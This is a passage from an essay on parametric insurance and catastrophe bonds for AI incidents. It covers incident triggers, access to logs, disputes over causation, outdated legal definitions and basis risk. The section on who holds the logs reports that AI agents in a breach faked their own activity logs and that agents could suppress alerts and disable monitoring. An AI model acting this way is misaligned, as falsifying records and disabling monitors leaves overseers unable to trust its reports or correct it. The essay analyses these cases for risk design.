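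Adding a second law to the trigger would help only if it covered events the first one missed. New York's and Illinois's laws would have missed the same events as California's, because all three define a critical safety incident in the same words. The EU's rules fail for a different reason, but they may also have missed the Hugging Face case.

### Who holds the logs?

A trigger based on what an AI system did depends on a record of its actions, which the developer keeps. According to Mission Local, the independent investigation of the Hugging Face breach found that the agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. California's lawsuit also cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. Unlike a hurricane, which can destroy a weather station but can't falsify its readings, an AI system can tamper with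 the record the trigger depends on, so even an honest developer might give the insurer wrong data.

Outside investigators can help, but only on terms the developer allows. OpenAI let researchers from METR and Redwood Research examine the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. Their report came out in late August, about six weeks after the breach became public. That is quick compared with a lawsuit, and the findings were valuable. But the researchers had agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had responded, and an insurer would want to know about both to judge whether the developer had been reckless or had ignored warnings.

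Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim, although investigators might need deep access to the model, which raises worries about security and trade secrets. A bond could go further and require the developer to send a continuous copy of its logs to an independent custodian. It could also adopt the rule in Article 73 that a supplier must not alter a system in ways that might obscure the cause of an incident until it has told the authorities. These terms have to be in the contract from the start, because a developer that has just had an embarrassing incident has little reason to agree to them.

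### Did the AI cause the harm?

Good logs may still leave the cause of a loss in doubt. Trout and colleagues point out that without proper records it is often impossible to tell whether a loss came from a fault in the model or from how the customer set it up. They recommend excluding losses that begin at the model provider, but insurers and customers would still argue over the cause.

Readers of Reti and Weil's essay raised harder cases in the comments on AI Frontiers. One asked what it means for an AI to control resources if the account is in the name of a person who does whatever the AI wants. The reader also asked about an AI that tricks a human into helping, several AIs from different companies acting together, and a biological weapon that an AI helped to obtain and a human released. Industry-wide loss totals have the same problem, because somebody must still decide which losses count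 as AI losses, and most insurers don't record that today.

In the suicide cases, nobody disputes that a conversation with a chatbot took place, and there may be a full transcript. But a court has to decide how far the conversation contributed to the death, which no instrument can measure.

A contract must also say what counts as one event. Insurers usually group losses by time and place, but Trout and colleagues note that these tests work badly for digital harm. Suppose one version of a chatbot seriously harms 60 users in 20 countries over six months. If an incident means one conversation, there were 60 incidents, and none reaches a threshold of 50 serious injuries. If it means one defect in one version, there was one incident and the contract pays in full. Trout and colleagues suggest that the contract name the common factor in advance, such as errors from one bad dataset. That settles the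 legal question, but an expert must then trace each harm to that factor, which delays payment.

### Definitions that age within a year

SB 53 was less than a year old when the Hugging Face breach showed a gap in it. Constantin reports that in August 2026 OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or evaluation. OpenAI proposed covering conduct that could get past another company's security and compromise its confidential information. That wording would probably cover the Hugging Face breach, but it follows the details of that breach so closely that it might not cover the next kind of incident.

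From January 2027, the law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend yearly updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The review need not cover the definition of a critical safety incident, so the wording on which a payout would depend could go without an update. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, says California must still ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. DLA Piper (2025) found that many terms in the EU AI Act's definition of a serious incident were vague or undefined, and the European Commission has drafted guidance to clarify them.

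Arnold and Llerena want regulators to be able to adjust what companies must report as they learn which events matter. This suits a reporting law but causes problems for a bond that refers to the law. If California lowered its threshold in the second year of a four-year bond, the chance of a payout would rise while investors still earned the old rate. The bond could fix the definition on the day of sale, but the definition would then become outdated, as the maize assumption in Malawi's drought policy did. A one-year term limits both problems, though the developer would have to buy new cover every year, possibly just after an incident had frightened investors.

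### A fixed sum against an unknown debt

Even with a perfect trigger, the payment wouldn't match what a developer owes. Suppose somebody sues a developer after an AI incident, and the case can end in three ways. The developer has a parametric policy that pays $100 million as soon as the incident occurs. The chances and costs of each outcome are invented, and the costs include legal fees.

| Outcome | Chance | Cost to the developer | After the payout |
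|---|---|---|---|
| Court dismisses the case | 50% | $4 million | $96 million too much |
| Parties settle | 30% | $60 million | $40 million too much |
| Developer loses | 20% | $400 million | $300 million too little |

The payout equals the average cost of $100 million, but it doesn't match the actual cost in any of the cases. The developer's best and worst outcomes are $396 million apart with or without the policy, because it pays the same sum in each case. A liability policy with a $400 million limit and no deductible would cover the whole cost in each row. It would also pay $100 million on average, so the two policies would cost the same before the insurers add their margins.

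Fast payment is also less useful to a defendant. Grenada needed money within weeks of Hurricane Ivan to pay salaries, but the developer in the example may not owe damages for years, and by then it might have spent the $100 million on something else.

Investigators, lawyers and engineers bill a developer in the first weeks after an incident, and their bills vary less than damages do. A policy that paid $3 million after a confirmed incident would match these costs reasonably well, and the payout would be too small to tempt anyone into causing an incident. A frontier developer could easily cover that sum itself, but a smaller company that builds products on another company's model might not be able to.

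### Would a victim, a business or a state do better?

Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. A first-party policy that paid a fixed sum after a confirmed intrusion would have paid Hugging Face, the company that suffered the loss, without waiting for OpenAI's admission or a court ruling. Hugging Face held much of the evidence, and an outside forensic firm could have checked it. But the best trigger for such a policy would be an intrusion by anyone, human or machine, since the cleanup costs the same either way, and that would make it ordinary cyber insurance with a quicker payment.

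Payouts are harder to get to individual victims. A family can buy life insurance, which pays a fixed sum on a death regardless of fault, but few families buy much of it for a teenager. Caribbean governments list in advance the fishers who will receive a payout, but nobody can predict which users a chatbot will harm.

A state could also leave AI out of the trigger. After an attack on the power grid, it would have to shelter people and keep hospitals running long before anyone established whether the attackers had used AI. A policy could pay $100 million once a set number of households had been without power for 48 hours, according to the grid operator's figures. If such blackouts happen once in 25 years and AI causes one in ten of them, cover for every cause would have an expected payout of $4 million a year, against $400,000 for cover that paid only when AI was the cause. The broader policy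 would cost about ten times as much, but the state would get money after every such blackout without having to prove its cause.

This kind of trigger works only for harm that people can count quickly, such as lost power or closed hospitals. A slow harm, such as thousands of wrongly rejected job applicants, could not be counted quickly, and the state would have less need for emergency cash.

### Cover for accuracy and for lost jobs

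Munich Re's performance cover, which pays out when a tool misses an agreed accuracy target, avoids most disputes about causes. But it only works for tasks with a checkable right answer, such as a mortgage assessment.

A payment that grows with the shortfall in accuracy would track the loss better than a flat sum. Suppose a lender's tool assesses 10,000 applications a year and the parties agree on 95% accuracy, which allows 500 errors. At 91% accuracy, the tool would make 900. If the policy paid an invented rate of $5,000 for each of the 400 extra errors, the lender would receive $2 million. The lender would still bear some basis risk, because wrongly rejecting a good borrower loses it a fee, while wrongly accepting a bad one can lose it most of a loan. The rate could differ between the two kinds of error, as long as the lender could not choose which applications to count.

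None of the three real cases would have triggered a policy like this, because the Hugging Face agents, the chatbots and the pirated books did not involve a tool that missed an agreed target. The cover suits routine errors by a business's own tools.

The other existing product pays workers who lose their jobs to AI. Artemis' *Artificial intelligence taken your job?* describes SingularityShield, which the startup Singularity launched for office and other knowledge workers in the UK and the US. It pays only if the company's own index of how far AI is displacing an occupation passes an agreed threshold and the worker loses the job involuntarily, with a separation notice as proof. The policy then pays up to half of the worker's net pay for 3, 6 or 12 months, whichever term the worker chose. Someone who took home $5,000 a month and chose six months would get at most $15,000.

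The worker doesn't have to prove that AI caused the layoff, because the policy relies on the index instead. This simplifies claims but creates basis risk in both directions. A translator whose employer replaces the whole team with software gets nothing if the index for translators is below the threshold. A translator whose employer goes bankrupt for unrelated reasons gets paid if the index is above it.

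Singularity sells the cover and also controls the measurement, since it compiles the index from company filings, official statistics and market data. It publishes its weightings, so a policyholder can check the formula but not easily the judgement behind it. At launch the company said it would work with established insurers or reinsurers, but it did not name any.

The harder problem for the insurer is that the index crosses its threshold for a whole occupation at once. Suppose 10,000 translators hold the $15,000 policy and 2% of them lose their jobs in an ordinary year. The insurer pays nothing while the index is below the threshold. If AI pushes the index over the threshold and layoffs rise to 20%, the insurer owes $30 million that year. Selling policies to more translators would only increase the bill, and adding accountants or programmers would help only if AI affected their jobs at a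 different time.
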